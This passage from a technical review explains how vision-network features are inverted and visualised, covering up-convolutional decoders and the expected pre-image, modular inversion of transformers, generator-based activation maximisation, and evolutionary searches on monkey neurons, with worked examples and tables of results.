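Repeating the search with different priors and starting images can help separate their effects from the network's. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel is brighter under the penalty on squared values, the smoothness penalty and MACO's restriction, which correctly suggests that the unit gives it more weight. The amount of contrast changes with each prior, so it is poor evidence about the weights. This comparison is less conclusive with real networks, because most hand-written priors favour smooth images and can hide the same fine detail. Priors learned from photographs produce more realistic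 images, but Olah and colleagues point out that they also make it harder to tell which parts of the image come from the network.

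## Up-convolutional reconstruction and the expected pre-image

The activations of a deep layer usually fit many images, and a gradient search uses a hand-written penalty to choose one. Up-convolutional reconstruction replaces the search with a second network, a decoder, which learns from photographs what image to return. Dosovitskiy and Brox train the decoder to minimise the squared error between its output and the original photograph. Ideally, it then returns the expected pre-image, which is the average of all natural images that give the stated activations, weighted by how likely each one is. Despite its name, this average is not always a pre-image, because the network can give different activations when the average is fed back into it.

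### Training one decoder per layer

The method has four steps:

1. Take a trained network, in this case a close copy of AlexNet, and freeze its weights.
2. Run the photographs of the ImageNet training set through it and pair each one with the activations of the chosen layer.
3. Train a decoder that takes the activations as input and outputs an image. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the squared difference between each output and the matching photograph.
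4. Give the decoder the activations of a new photograph. One forward pass produces the picture.

With the rectified map of the striped image and a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are all 1, an up-convolutional layer spaces the values out and fills the gaps as follows:

```
feature map     spaced out       convolved
3  0            3  0  0  0       3  3  0  0
2  0            0  0  0  0       3  3  0  0
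                2  0  0  0       2  2  0  0
                0  0  0  0       2  2  0  0
```

This filter only copies each value into its own block. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders learn 5 × 5 filters, which can turn a value into an edge or a patch of texture and blend it with its neighbours.

The decoder for the 1,000 class scores begins with three fully connected layers, whose output is reshaped into 256 feature maps of 4 × 4. Five up-convolutional layers then enlarge these to a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. The decoders for convolutional layers begin with three convolutions instead, because their input already has a spatial layout.

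Training takes between 15 and 60 passes through the photographs, and every layer needs its own decoder. Qin and colleagues therefore list the amount of computation as a disadvantage compared with gradient inversion. Once trained, though, a decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's search takes 6 seconds. It also doesn't need the gradient of the features, so it can invert features that have none. Dosovitskiy and Brox mention that it could possibly be used on recordings from a real brain.

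### Why squared error gives an average

Fix one set of activations, and let m be the probability-weighted average of the images x that give it. If the decoder answers with some image c, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

```
E‖x − c‖²  =  E‖x − m‖²  +  ‖m − c‖²
```

E stands for the average over the images x. Multiplying out the left side also produces a term 2(m − c) · E(x − m), which is zero because m is the average of x. The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = m, so the best answer is m. A decoder that can choose its answer separately for every set of activations therefore minimises the total error by giving the average for each.

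A real decoder comes close to this ideal only under four conditions:

- The training set is large enough. Two photographs hardly ever give exactly the same activations, so the decoder has to estimate the average from photographs with similar ones.
- The decoder is flexible enough to compute the average.
- Training succeeds in bringing the error close to its minimum.
- The new images come from the same distribution as the training images. A decoder trained on holiday photographs gives the wrong average for X-rays.

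Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret the amount of blur in a reconstructed image as a measure of how much information about the original the features discard. This interpretation depends on having a strong, well-trained decoder, because a weak or badly trained one also produces blur.

### One pixel and its absolute value

Suppose an image is a single pixel x and the network computes φ(x) = |x|. In the training images, x is +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 with probability 0.25. Both values give the feature 1, so the decoder always receives the same input. The output that minimizes its expected squared error is the mean, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5.

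This answer matches neither of the two possible pixels. It also fails the re-encoding check, because feeding it back into the network gives an activation of |0.5| = 0.5 instead of 1. If the probabilities are reversed, the decoder's answer becomes −0.5, although φ is unchanged.

A gradient search for a pixel with |x| = 1 ends at +1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below. Both re-encode to exactly 1, and the probabilities play no part. With the original probabilities, the three answers compare as follows:

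| Answer | Expected squared error of the pixel | Squared error of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (decoder) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| +1 (gradient search) | 1 | 0 |
| −1 (gradient search) | 3 | 0 |

The decoder has the smallest image error and the search has the smallest feature error, because those are the errors they minimise.

The average does not fail the re-encoding check in every layer. The striped image and the grey image from the previous section both give the activations (3, 0, 2, 0). If the striped one makes up 90% of cases and the grey one 10%, the expected pre-image is:

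```
0     0.95  1     0.05
0     0.95  1     0.05
0     0.95  1     0.05
0.05  0.05  0.05  0.05
```

This image also gives (3, 0, 2, 0). An image produces a given output from a single convolution followed by rectifiers if certain weighted sums of its pixels equal fixed values and others are at most zero. If two images meet these conditions, so does any average of them. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two layers. The first layer still distinguishes +1 from −1, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the second adds the two values and gives 1 for both.

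The example also shows that a clear picture can be misleading. The activations don't determine the second column, which could be white or grey. It comes out almost white only because striped images were common in the training set, and the picture therefore looks like the original stripe.

### Features that contain no colour

Dosovitskiy and Brox first tested their method on three hand-designed features. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) records how strong the edges are in each direction within small cells of the image. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) describes the surroundings of selected points, and LBP (local binary patterns) compares each pixel with its neighbours.

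They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction and the photograph, divided by the average distance between two test photographs. For HOG, the decoder's error was 0.24, compared with 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient inversion and 0.61 for HOGgles, an older method. The decoders for SIFT and LBP reached 0.28 and 0.38. Outputting the average photograph every time would give an error of roughly 0.7, because the squared distance between two random images is on average twice the squared distance between an image and the mean.

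The decoder's advantage is real, but the measure favours it, as in the one-pixel example. Dosovitskiy and Brox say the result is to be expected. They give no figures for how well either method's pictures reproduce the HOG features, so the comparison shows only that the decoder predicts photographs better.

The decoders add colour that the features do not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed all three kinds of feature from grey versions of the photographs, yet the decoders produced colour images and often got sky, sea, grass and trees right. They left some areas grey, such as people in one photograph, and sometimes chose a wrong colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox also report that the decoders for the three kinds of feature usually agreed on the colours. Because all three decoders learned from the same photographs, this agreement is not independent evidence that the colours are right.

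It is less clear how the decoder recovers brightness. HOG normalises its values, which should remove a region's absolute brightness, yet the decoder reproduced dark regions as dark. Dosovitskiy and Brox suspected that a small constant in the normalisation preserved some brightness information. They ruled this out by multiplying the image by 10 and by 0.1, which hardly changed the reconstruction. They suggest that the decoder uses the scene's content and also adds up edges across the image, since a series of dark-to-light edges implies that one side is darker.

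The decoder could recover brightness only once it had layers that combine information from large areas of the image. With a less capable decoder, the same features would have appeared to contain no information about brightness, so the decoder's flexibility matters in practice.

### AlexNet layer by layer

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers look very similar to the photographs but gradually lose fine detail in deeper layers. Quality drops sharply at fc6, the first fully connected layer, where the error is about twice that of conv5. Reconstructions from the last layer, fc8, are blurry but still have the right colours and the rough position of large objects.

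Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the same layers are sharper than the decoder's, but in the upper layers the colours and positions are wrong. Even in the lower layers, the pictures' error is much higher than the decoder's because the colours and the exact positions of small details don't quite match the photograph.

To estimate how much of the blur comes from AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders with the same design, adjusting AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's so that the whole system learned to reproduce the image. The autoencoders reproduced photographs almost perfectly from conv5, and their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were much less blurry. The number and size of the layers therefore cannot explain all of the blur in the reconstructions made with AlexNet's weights fixed.

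Dosovitskiy and Brox use the gap between the two to estimate how much information AlexNet loses by learning to classify images. This may be an overestimate, because retraining can preserve more information but can also make the same information easier to decode.

The autoencoder results confirm that the decoder affects the error. The best reconstructions came from conv4, and those from conv1 were worse. Everything in conv4 has passed through conv1, so an ideal decoder could do at least as well from conv1. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the difference to the first layer's large stride and pooling, which discard much of the detail, and to the deeper networks learning a better image prior for filling it in.

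### Why the decoder finds colours that the gradient search loses

The decoder recovers colour and position from the class scores and the gradient search does not, because they draw on different sets of images. A gradient search can return any image with the right scores, including images that no camera would take. A blue apple with a faint pattern added to it could match the scores of a green one, and a smoothness penalty does not favour green. The decoder averages only over the kinds of photograph in its training set. If nearly all photographs with similar scores show something green on the left, the average is green on the left.

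The class scores therefore don't determine colour among all possible images, but they make it fairly predictable among photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi's result concerns all possible images and Dosovitskiy and Brox's concerns photographs, so both can be correct.

The size of the scores may also play a part. The gradient search reduces the total mismatch across all the scores, and small differences between low scores add little to that total. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's tests, a mismatch of 5% to 9% remained at fc8. If the colour information lies in these small differences, the search can stop before it has matched them, whereas a decoder can learn to amplify them.

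An experiment with a photograph of a red apple suggests that much of the information about an image lies in the scores of the less likely classes. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the apple's hue to green and to blue. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate (with 93% confidence), the green one as a Granny Smith apple (99%) and the blue one as a croquet ball (96%), and the decoder recovered the colour of each from fc8. They then decoded fc8 with the five highest class scores set to zero, and again with all the other scores set to zero. The reconstruction depended mostly on the other 995 scores.

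The changed classifications show, without any decoder, that AlexNet responds to colour. The evidence for where the network stores colour information is weaker, because setting scores to zero creates combinations of scores that no photograph produces and that the decoder was not trained on.

### Which properties of the activations matter

Dosovitskiy and Brox used the same approach to test whether the exact strength of each activation matters. They replaced every non-zero activation in a layer with one fixed value, chosen to keep the norm unchanged. For example, (0, 3, 0, 4) becomes (0, 3.5, 0, 3.5). This hardly affected the reconstruction from fc6, so nearly all the information that the decoder uses lies in which units are active. Setting a random half of the activations to zero made the reconstruction worse than this replacement did.

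In fc6 and fc7, removing a random half of the activations and then equalising the rest made the pictures substantially worse. Removing the weakest half before equalising made them only slightly worse. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that an activation's strength may indicate how important it is, even though its exact value adds little. The autoencoders were very sensitive to all these changes, so AlexNet's robustness seems to come from its training, which included randomly switching units off.

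The decoder can also be given activations that no photograph produced. Dosovitskiy and Brox mixed the activations of two photographs. Mixing in conv5 laid one picture over the other, while mixing in fc6 gradually changed one picture into the other. They also sampled each unit's activation independently from the values it takes on real photographs. The resulting pictures looked like abstract art for conv5 and somewhat realistic for the fully connected layers.

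The random activations don't encode a scene, so much of the realism must come from the decoder. Pictures from the autoencoders' decoders looked far less natural. Dosovitskiy and Brox infer that decoding AlexNet's features requires a strong image prior, which the decoder learns because the features leave much of the image undetermined.

A decoder can also produce an image for a single unit if it is given one non-zero activation and zeros for the rest of the layer. For units in fc8, which represent classes, the results look like an average of all the images in the class, and some are hard to interpret. Such an image is an estimate of the photographs that usually go with the activation, whereas activation maximisation looks for an input that activates the unit strongly. The decoder also makes this estimate from an input unlike any it was trained on.

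### Chains of smaller decoders

Training a separate decoder for each layer of a large network takes a lot of computation. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained small modules instead. Each module converts the activations of one stage into those of the stage before, so a chain of modules can reconstruct the image. They applied this method to several vision transformers, including the image classifiers ViT and Swin, and to DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. For DETR, the modules needed 96 million weights, compared with 358 million for separate decoders.

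Rathjens and colleagues compared the two approaches on pixel error and on how well the original network performed on the reconstructed images. The second measure is a loose form of the re-encoding check. It uses classification accuracy for Swin and ViT, and average precision (a detection score) for DETR. The pixel errors are in hundredths.

| Network and stage | Pixel error, single decoder | Pixel error, modules | Task score, single decoder | Task score, modules |
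|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, last stage | 1.78 | 2.91 | 17% | 46% |
| DETR, encoder | 4.28 | 4.60 | 2% | 5% |
| ViT, encoder | 0.75 | 0.94 | 60% | 60% |

The single decoder always had the lower pixel error, as the proof suggests, but Swin recognised far more of the modules' pictures. Rathjens and colleagues explain that a single decoder fills in missing information with averages over the training images. The resulting grey, structureless areas keep the error low but lack the features a network uses to recognise objects.

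A chain of modules does not necessarily give the expected pre-image. In the one-pixel example, a module for the second layer receives |x| = 1 and returns (0.75, 0.25), a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The next module was not trained on such activations, since a pixel cannot be both positive and negative. If it subtracts the second number from the first, it returns 0.5, the expected pre-image. If it treats them as a distorted (1, 0), it returns 1. This result is sharper and passes the re-encoding check but may have the wrong sign, so a more recognisable picture can contain more guesswork.

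### A red stop sign from a green one

This guesswork makes Rathjens and colleagues' main findings harder to interpret. They changed the colours of objects in photographs and reconstructed the images from successive stages of ViT and DETR. The reconstructions from ViT kept the new colours throughout, but those from DETR lost them in the later stages, so that a green stop sign became red and a grey giraffe yellow. They conclude that DETR shifts objects towards prototypical colours.

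A simpler explanation for the red stop sign is that the decoder supplies the colour. If DETR discards the sign's colour, a decoder that minimises squared error will reconstruct it in the average colour of the stop signs in its training images, which is red. The picture is good evidence that information about the actual colour is missing, but poor evidence that DETR represents the sign as red. Rathjens and colleagues trained several versions of each module to rule out accidents of training, but this does not distinguish between the two explanations, because all the versions learned from the same kind of photograph.

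A test that needs no decoder also supports the loss of colour. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured whole images, ViT's classification accuracy fell, while DETR's detection performance was unaffected. However, the test compares networks on different tasks and datasets.

Some of the pictures also contain objects or details that are not in the photographs. In one, a man with a tie appears to wear a suit. Other pictures leave out objects that DETR fails to detect. Rathjens and colleagues attribute such changes to what DETR has learned about scenes, but they acknowledge that it is hard to trace a property of a picture to a particular stage.

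One of their own experiments shows how easily a decoder can hide missing information. When they replaced a random 20% of the vectors in DETR's intermediate output with noise, the pictures became slightly more blurred and changed colour a little, but viewers could not tell which parts were affected because the decoder filled them with plausible content. Restricting the last module to one vector per image patch made the corrupted patches visible, but considerably reduced overall quality.

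Rathjens and colleagues also looked for the cause of the difference between the two networks. Retraining DETR for classification did not remove its tendency towards typical colours and shapes, but shortening its convolutional part to two blocks did, and the reconstructions then preserved much more of the individual object. The researchers consider the convolutional part a major cause, though not necessarily the only one.

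### Comparing two networks with the same kind of decoder

Decoders are more trustworthy when they are used to compare networks. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP is trained to match images with captions. SigLIP2 is also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. For each network, they froze the weights and trained a decoder of the same design on 115,000 photographs.

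Because both decoders have the same design and training images, differences between their reconstructions should come mainly from the features. Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by running it and the original image through a separate image network and measuring how similar the outputs were. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four image sizes, whether the scoring network was CLIP or a larger SigLIP2, and the differences were statistically significant.

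The result supports the conclusion of Allakhverdov and colleagues that SigLIP2 retains more information about the image than SigLIP, but SigLIP2's features might contain the same information in a form that is easier to decode. The researchers also rescaled every feature vector to the same length before decoding, so the comparison leaves out any information in the lengths. The two networks learned from different parts of the same data collection, English only for SigLIP and multilingual for SigLIP2, so they differ in more than their training tasks.

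They also edited images by changing the features. From 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, they estimated a single matrix that turns the features of an original into those of its copy. When they applied the matrix to the features of other photographs and decoded the result, the pictures had red and blue swapped, almost exactly as if the photographs themselves had been changed.

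This is better evidence about the features than the colours in the HOG experiment, because Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted the matrix without using the decoder, and swapping red and blue often gives unnatural colours that a decoder would not produce by itself. A similar matrix for adding colour to grey photographs worked best for things with predictable colours, such as grass, sky and skin. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that a decoder can give implausible results when edited features are unlike any it was trained on.

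### A wing patch missing from the picture

Besides adding details, a decoder can leave out details that the features contain. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) found this in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* with two blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which differ in a chestnut-coloured patch on the wing. They trained decoders for the last four blocks of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. In their example pictures, the patch is harder to see in reconstructions from later blocks.

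To find out whether the features had also lost the difference, Furutanpey and Bunte trained some classifiers on the features and others on the decoder's pictures, all to recognise 200 bird species. They tested the classifiers on only the two species, with 30 photographs of each. The table gives the average result of two classifiers for each kind of input.

| Block | Accuracy from features | Accuracy from reconstructions |
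|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| 14 | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 82.5% |

The decoder computes its picture from the features alone, so the picture cannot contain more information about the species than the features do. In block 16, the two species can still be told apart with 93.3% accuracy from the features, but with only 82.5% from the pictures. Judging the features by the pictures would therefore underestimate how well the features separate the two birds.

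The sample is only 60 photographs, so the gap in block 16 amounts to six or seven birds, and the standard errors of the two figures are about 3 and 5 percentage points. The gap has the same direction in all four blocks, but the four results aren't independent because they come from the same photographs. The test also doesn't establish that the classifiers used the wing patch, since the species may differ in other visible ways.

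Training with squared error may explain the loss of the patch. A patch of 500 pixels covers about 1% of a 224 × 224 image, so getting its colour wrong adds little to the total error, even if that colour distinguishes two species. The decoders also learned from general ImageNet photographs, not from close-ups of these birds. A decoder trained on birds, or with a penalty for losing differences between species, might preserve the patch using the same features.

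## Searching through a learned image generator

Activation maximisation can also restrict its search to images that a decoder can make. The search adjusts the decoder's input, a list of numbers called the code, until the resulting image strongly activates a chosen unit in the network under study. But if the decoder cannot make the pattern that activates the unit most, the search returns a realistic image that activates it less, and the image does not show that anything is missing.

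### Following the gradient back to the code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, introduced this method under the name DGN-AM. Let z be the code, G(z) the image that the generator makes from it and a the unit's activation. The search looks for

```
z* = the code z with the highest  a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖
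```

where λ is 0.005. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and the steps are:

1. Start with a random code.
2. Generate the image and run it through the network under study.
3. Backpropagate from the unit to the pixels, then on through the generator to the code.
4. Move the code a small step along this gradient.
5. Clip every number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs, then repeat from step 2.

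The generator is an up-convolutional network that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained to reconstruct images from the features of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Training on squared error alone would have produced blurry averages, so they added two terms to the loss. One penalizes differences between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original photograph, and the other penalizes reconstructions that a second network, the discriminator, can distinguish from real photographs.

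Nguyen and colleagues tried generators for four layers and got the best pictures from fc6, the first fully connected layer. Generators for convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, although these layers allow the most accurate reconstructions. In reconstruction, the code comes from a photograph, so its parts already fit together, but here the search has to build the whole code from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, nothing constrains the search to produce one robin rather than four.

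They also chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was, so a clear picture is not evidence of a high activation.

### A preferred pattern that the generator cannot make

In a simplified example, each image has two pixels, x1 and x2, measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative, and the image's norm is at most 5. The generator learned from photographs in which the two pixels are always equal, so G(z) = (z, z). Unit p computes 3x1 + 4x2, and unit q computes 4x1 − 3x2.

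By the chain rule, the gradient for the code z is the sum of each pixel's gradient times the rate at which that pixel changes with z. Both rates are 1, so the gradient is 3 + 4 = 7 for p and 4 − 3 = 1 for q. Both searches raise z until the image reaches the norm limit.

| Unit | Pixel search | Activation | Generator search | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 3x1 + 4x2 | (3, 4) | 25 | (3.54, 3.54) | 24.7 |
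| q = 4x1 − 3x2 | (4, −3) | 25 | (3.54, 3.54) | 3.5 |

The search produces the same image for both units. This image is nearly the best possible for p, but it reaches 14% of the maximum for q and doesn't show that q responds to contrast between the pixels.

The pixel search exposes the problem because it reaches a higher activation than the search through the generator. Comparing the generator's result with photographs would not, because every photograph in this example also has equal pixels and none can activate q more strongly. In a real network, though, a pixel search can reach a high activation with meaningless noise, so a gap between the two searches doesn't prove that the generator has missed an interesting pattern.

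The image (3.54, 3.54) activates q more than any other image with equal pixels, but it is a poor guide to what q computes.

### Does the picture come from the unit or the generator?

To find out how much the generator contributes, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They made the copies by cutting the photographs into quarters and rearranging them for one network, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring the images for the third. They then used the same generator to make pictures for all the class units.

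Units for ordinary classes gave coherent, naturally coloured and often sharp pictures. Units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, although the generator had learned only from normal photographs. So the units influence layout, colour and sharpness, and the generator can produce images unlike its training data. The test covers only alterations that the generator could produce, so it cannot show what the generator is unable to produce.

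For some class units, the pictures showed only part of an object or an odd view. In the "school bus" class, for example, only 2% of the training photographs show the bus in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views from five such classes into new classes of their own and trained a network on the enlarged set of classes. The units for the new classes produced standard views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows. The odd pictures had therefore reflected the training photographs, not a limit of the generator.

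### Networks and images the generator was not trained on

The ImageNet generator worked well for a network of the same design trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. Nguyen and colleagues compared the pictures it generated for this network's inner units with the image regions that Zhou and colleagues had found for the same units by covering parts of photographs. The two mostly agreed. For one unit known to respond to television screens, the generated pictures also showed people on television.

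Pictures for the 22-layer GoogLeNet were less realistic than those for CaffeNet, and pictures for a 50-layer ResNet were worse still, although all three networks were trained on ImageNet. Either the generator works better for networks that resemble the one it inverts, or the gradient deteriorates as it passes through more layers. This makes it risky to compare two networks by the quality of their pictures, since a less coherent picture may reflect how well the generator suits the network rather than what the unit responds to.

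The generator also gave poor pictures for CaffeNet's inner units that respond to human or animal faces. The older method with hand-written priors could show them, so comparing the two methods reveals this limitation of the generator.

Nguyen and colleagues made preferred videos for a network that recognises human activities, and consecutive frames did not follow smoothly from each other. This suggested that the network ignores the order of frames. They checked this without the generator by shuffling the frames of a real video, and the network's classification hardly changed.

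### Plug and Play networks: a prior on the code

DGN-AM tends to produce the same composition from every random start. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produces close-ups of the plant against a green background. The nine photographs that activate the unit most look much the same, so the generated images fairly represent what activates it most, though randomly chosen photographs of cardoons are more varied.

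Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, set out to produce this variety by adding a learned prior on the code. Each step has three parts:

```
new z = z + ε1 · (R(z) − z) + ε2 · (gradient of the log class probability) + noise
```

The first part pulls the code towards more typical codes. R is a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a corrupted code and is trained to return the original. The middle part raises the probability of the class, and the noise helps the search move between different images.

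A code with a single number shows why R works as a prior. Suppose the codes of photographs cluster around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the corruption adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If R receives 15, the best estimate of the original is 14, because some of the distance from 10 is probably noise. R(z) − z is then −1, a step back towards the common codes. As the noise shrinks, this difference divided by the noise variance approaches the gradient of the log probability of the code.

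The version with the best pictures computes R(z) without a separate network. It generates an image from the code and runs it through the encoder (the layers of AlexNet up to fc6), and the resulting fc6 activations are R(z). The prior therefore pulls each code towards its own re-encoding. The mathematical result requires a network trained to remove noise, but Nguyen and colleagues trained this version without noise, so the pull may not follow the true probabilities. When generating pictures, they set ε1 to 0.00001 and the noise to almost zero. A much larger ε1 made the pictures generic instead of specific to the class.

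With the new objective, an ideal version of this procedure would sample images in proportion to their probability given the class, so the pictures would show typical members of the class rather than the images that produce the strongest activation. This is closer to what a decoder estimates, although a decoder trained with squared error returns one average image instead of separate examples.

The variety is useful for units that respond to several patterns. Earlier work had labelled one unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer a face detector, but the images the method produced for it showed human faces, dogs' faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

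Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images that would receive a given caption. Many results were reasonable, but captions with "people" or "giraffe", which were not categories in the generator's training set, gave poor images. Some images were unrecognisable yet still scored highly for their caption, so a learned generator doesn't rule out the fooling patterns found in pixel searches. The generator may not be the only cause of these failures, since the captioning network is easy to fool and the gradients for different words can conflict.

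### Monkey neurons and searches without a gradient

Experimenters can't compute a gradient for a neuron in a brain, but a search can work with activations alone. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from the visual cortex of awake macaques while showing them generated images. A genetic algorithm scored each image by the neuron's firing. It kept the codes of high-scoring images, recombined and slightly altered them, and used the results to generate the next set of images.

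The resulting images activated the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. In the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, the search produced complex combinations of shapes, colours and textures, some resembling animals. Ponce and colleagues also found that a new image's similarity to the evolved ones predicted how a neuron would respond to it. This is stronger evidence of what the neuron responds to than a high firing rate alone, which applies only to the images in the search.

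Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the procedure on units of convolutional networks, where they could compare it with more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each search showed the unit 10,000 images, in 500 generations of 20. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the results were:

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random photographs | 30.67 |
| Best of all the photographs | 40.55 |
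| Best image in the search's last generation | 72.42 |

The search typically found images that activated units more strongly than the best photograph did in nearly all the layers that Xiao and Kreiman tested, across seven networks, including one trained on places. In the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, it did not do significantly better than 10,000 random photographs. The activations do not show whether the generator is unable to produce the patterns that activate these units most or the search failed to find them.

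These scores show that the generator can produce images that activate many units more than any available photograph does, but they don't show how close the search came to the maximum. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, which uses the same kind of generator, suggests that its range is this wide because codes unlike those of any training photograph can produce arbitrary patterns that resemble no particular object.

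Xiao and Kreiman also repeated searches from different starting codes, then generated images from codes halfway between two results. For units in the fully connected layers, these images activated the unit less than either result did. The images that strongly activate such a unit may therefore form separate groups.

### Realism against range

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, used two generators to search for preferred images of the same units. DeePSim, the generator from the earlier monkey experiments, makes textured pictures that mostly don't look like photographs, while BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects. DeePSim had an FID of 197 and BigGAN an FID of 10, where lower means closer to photographs. But DeePSim reproduced arbitrary photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to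 produce an object whatever the target.

Wang and Ponce found that DeePSim's images activated units of convolutional networks more strongly than the more realistic generator's images did, as in the two-pixel example. This held in every layer they tested, whether or not the search used gradients, and even for class units, though the difference was smaller there.

The monkey recordings gave a different result. A search counted as successful if it raised the firing rate significantly above its starting level. The table lists three areas of the visual cortex from the earliest stage to the latest.

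| Area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's first images activated neurons more than DeePSim's did, which left less room for improvement. But DeePSim also reached higher final firing rates in V1 and V4, so the different starting points don't explain the difference. In the inferotemporal cortex, the two reached similar final rates. Using a realistic generator therefore lowers the response only a little when a unit responds to something that pictures of objects contain, but lowers it a lot when the unit responds to simple patterns that BigGAN cannot show on their own.

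The generators also differ in their design, training and number of code values, and Wang and Ponce did not test these factors separately. BigGAN might be harder to search, but they think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BigGAN should then have done worse in every area.

For one recording site in the inferotemporal cortex, the BigGAN search ended with a bird-like animal on grass, and the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface. Both pictures activated the site about equally, though they share little more than a curved edge, which forms the animal's neck in the BigGAN picture. Someone who saw only that more realistic picture might be misled into concluding that the site responds to birds.

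Across the recordings, Wang and Ponce estimated maps of which parts of each image drove the response. Maps from the two generators correlated more when they came from the same site than from different sites, but the median correlation was only 0.13. Comparing generators can therefore help separate a unit's preference from the objects a generator adds, but the overlap is not always as clear as in the bird example.

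### DEXTER: searching through words

Modern diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, make more realistic pictures than these generators, but searching their codes does not guarantee realistic results. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, looked for codes that activate units inside Stable Diffusion. Two units reached activations of 14.3 and 11.7, far above their usual 3–5 and 2.5–3.5, yet most of the pictures for such units showed no recognisable object. Without a realistic starting image, the searches ended in noise.

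*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search much further by searching for words. BERT, a language network, fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from that sentence, and the classifier under study computes the chosen unit's activation for the image. The gradient of that activation passes back through all these networks to a set of adjustable numbers that steer BERT's choice of words.

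The gradient was too small by the time it reached those numbers, so Carnemolla and colleagues keep a record of how well each word has done on average and train the numbers to make BERT predict the best word so far. The search therefore relies partly on trial and error.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER with DiffExplainer, which also uses a diffusion model but adjusts the text input as continuous numbers instead of words. These two methods had the highest scores on CLIP-IQA, an automatic rating of image quality. In a separate study, 100 participants compared the two methods' pictures with photographs on which Grad-CAM heatmaps marked the important regions. They more often chose DEXTER for similarity in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture and colour.

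That split fits the difference in search space, because a few words specify an object more easily than an exact texture. If a unit detects a curved edge, the best available word might be "swan", and Stable Diffusion would add feathers and a lake that the unit doesn't respond to. The study didn't test for this kind of error, because it measured how closely the images resembled another visualisation method's output, not how strongly the unit responded to them.

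### Vis-Lens: moving a code without a search

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Vis-Lens, a method that avoids a separate search for every picture. Vis-Lens learns from images paired with the activations they caused in a brain region or in a unit of an artificial network. It trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code, on the images' CLIP features.

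Training moves the codes of images that raise the activation towards one centre and the codes of images that lower it towards another. The permitted spread around the centre is λ/|r|, where r is the activation and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the permitted spread is 2 for an image with an activation of 0.5 but only 0.25 for one with an activation of 4, so the images with the strongest activations end up closest to the centre. To make a new picture, the method encodes a photograph, moves its code towards one centre, decodes the result and passes it to a diffusion model.

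Zhao and colleagues compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, an earlier diffusion-based method, using brain scans of people looking at photographs. For seven brain regions, the table shows the average rise in activation, in standard deviations, and the FID.

| Region | Rise, Vis-Lens | Rise, BrainACTIV | FID, Vis-Lens | FID, BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE2p | 0.242 | 0.207 | 172.71 | 225.77 |
| IP0 | 0.498 | 0.463 | 173.34 | 213.17 |
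| IP1 | 0.153 | 0.044 | 178.01 | 200.14 |
| OFA | 1.052 | 1.155 | 173.66 | 216.15 |
| FFA | 0.891 | 0.976 | 153.70 | 256.44 |
| EBA | 0.963 | 1.160 | 137.33 | 188.59 |
| OPA | 0.699 | 0.699 | 166.01 | 225.37 |

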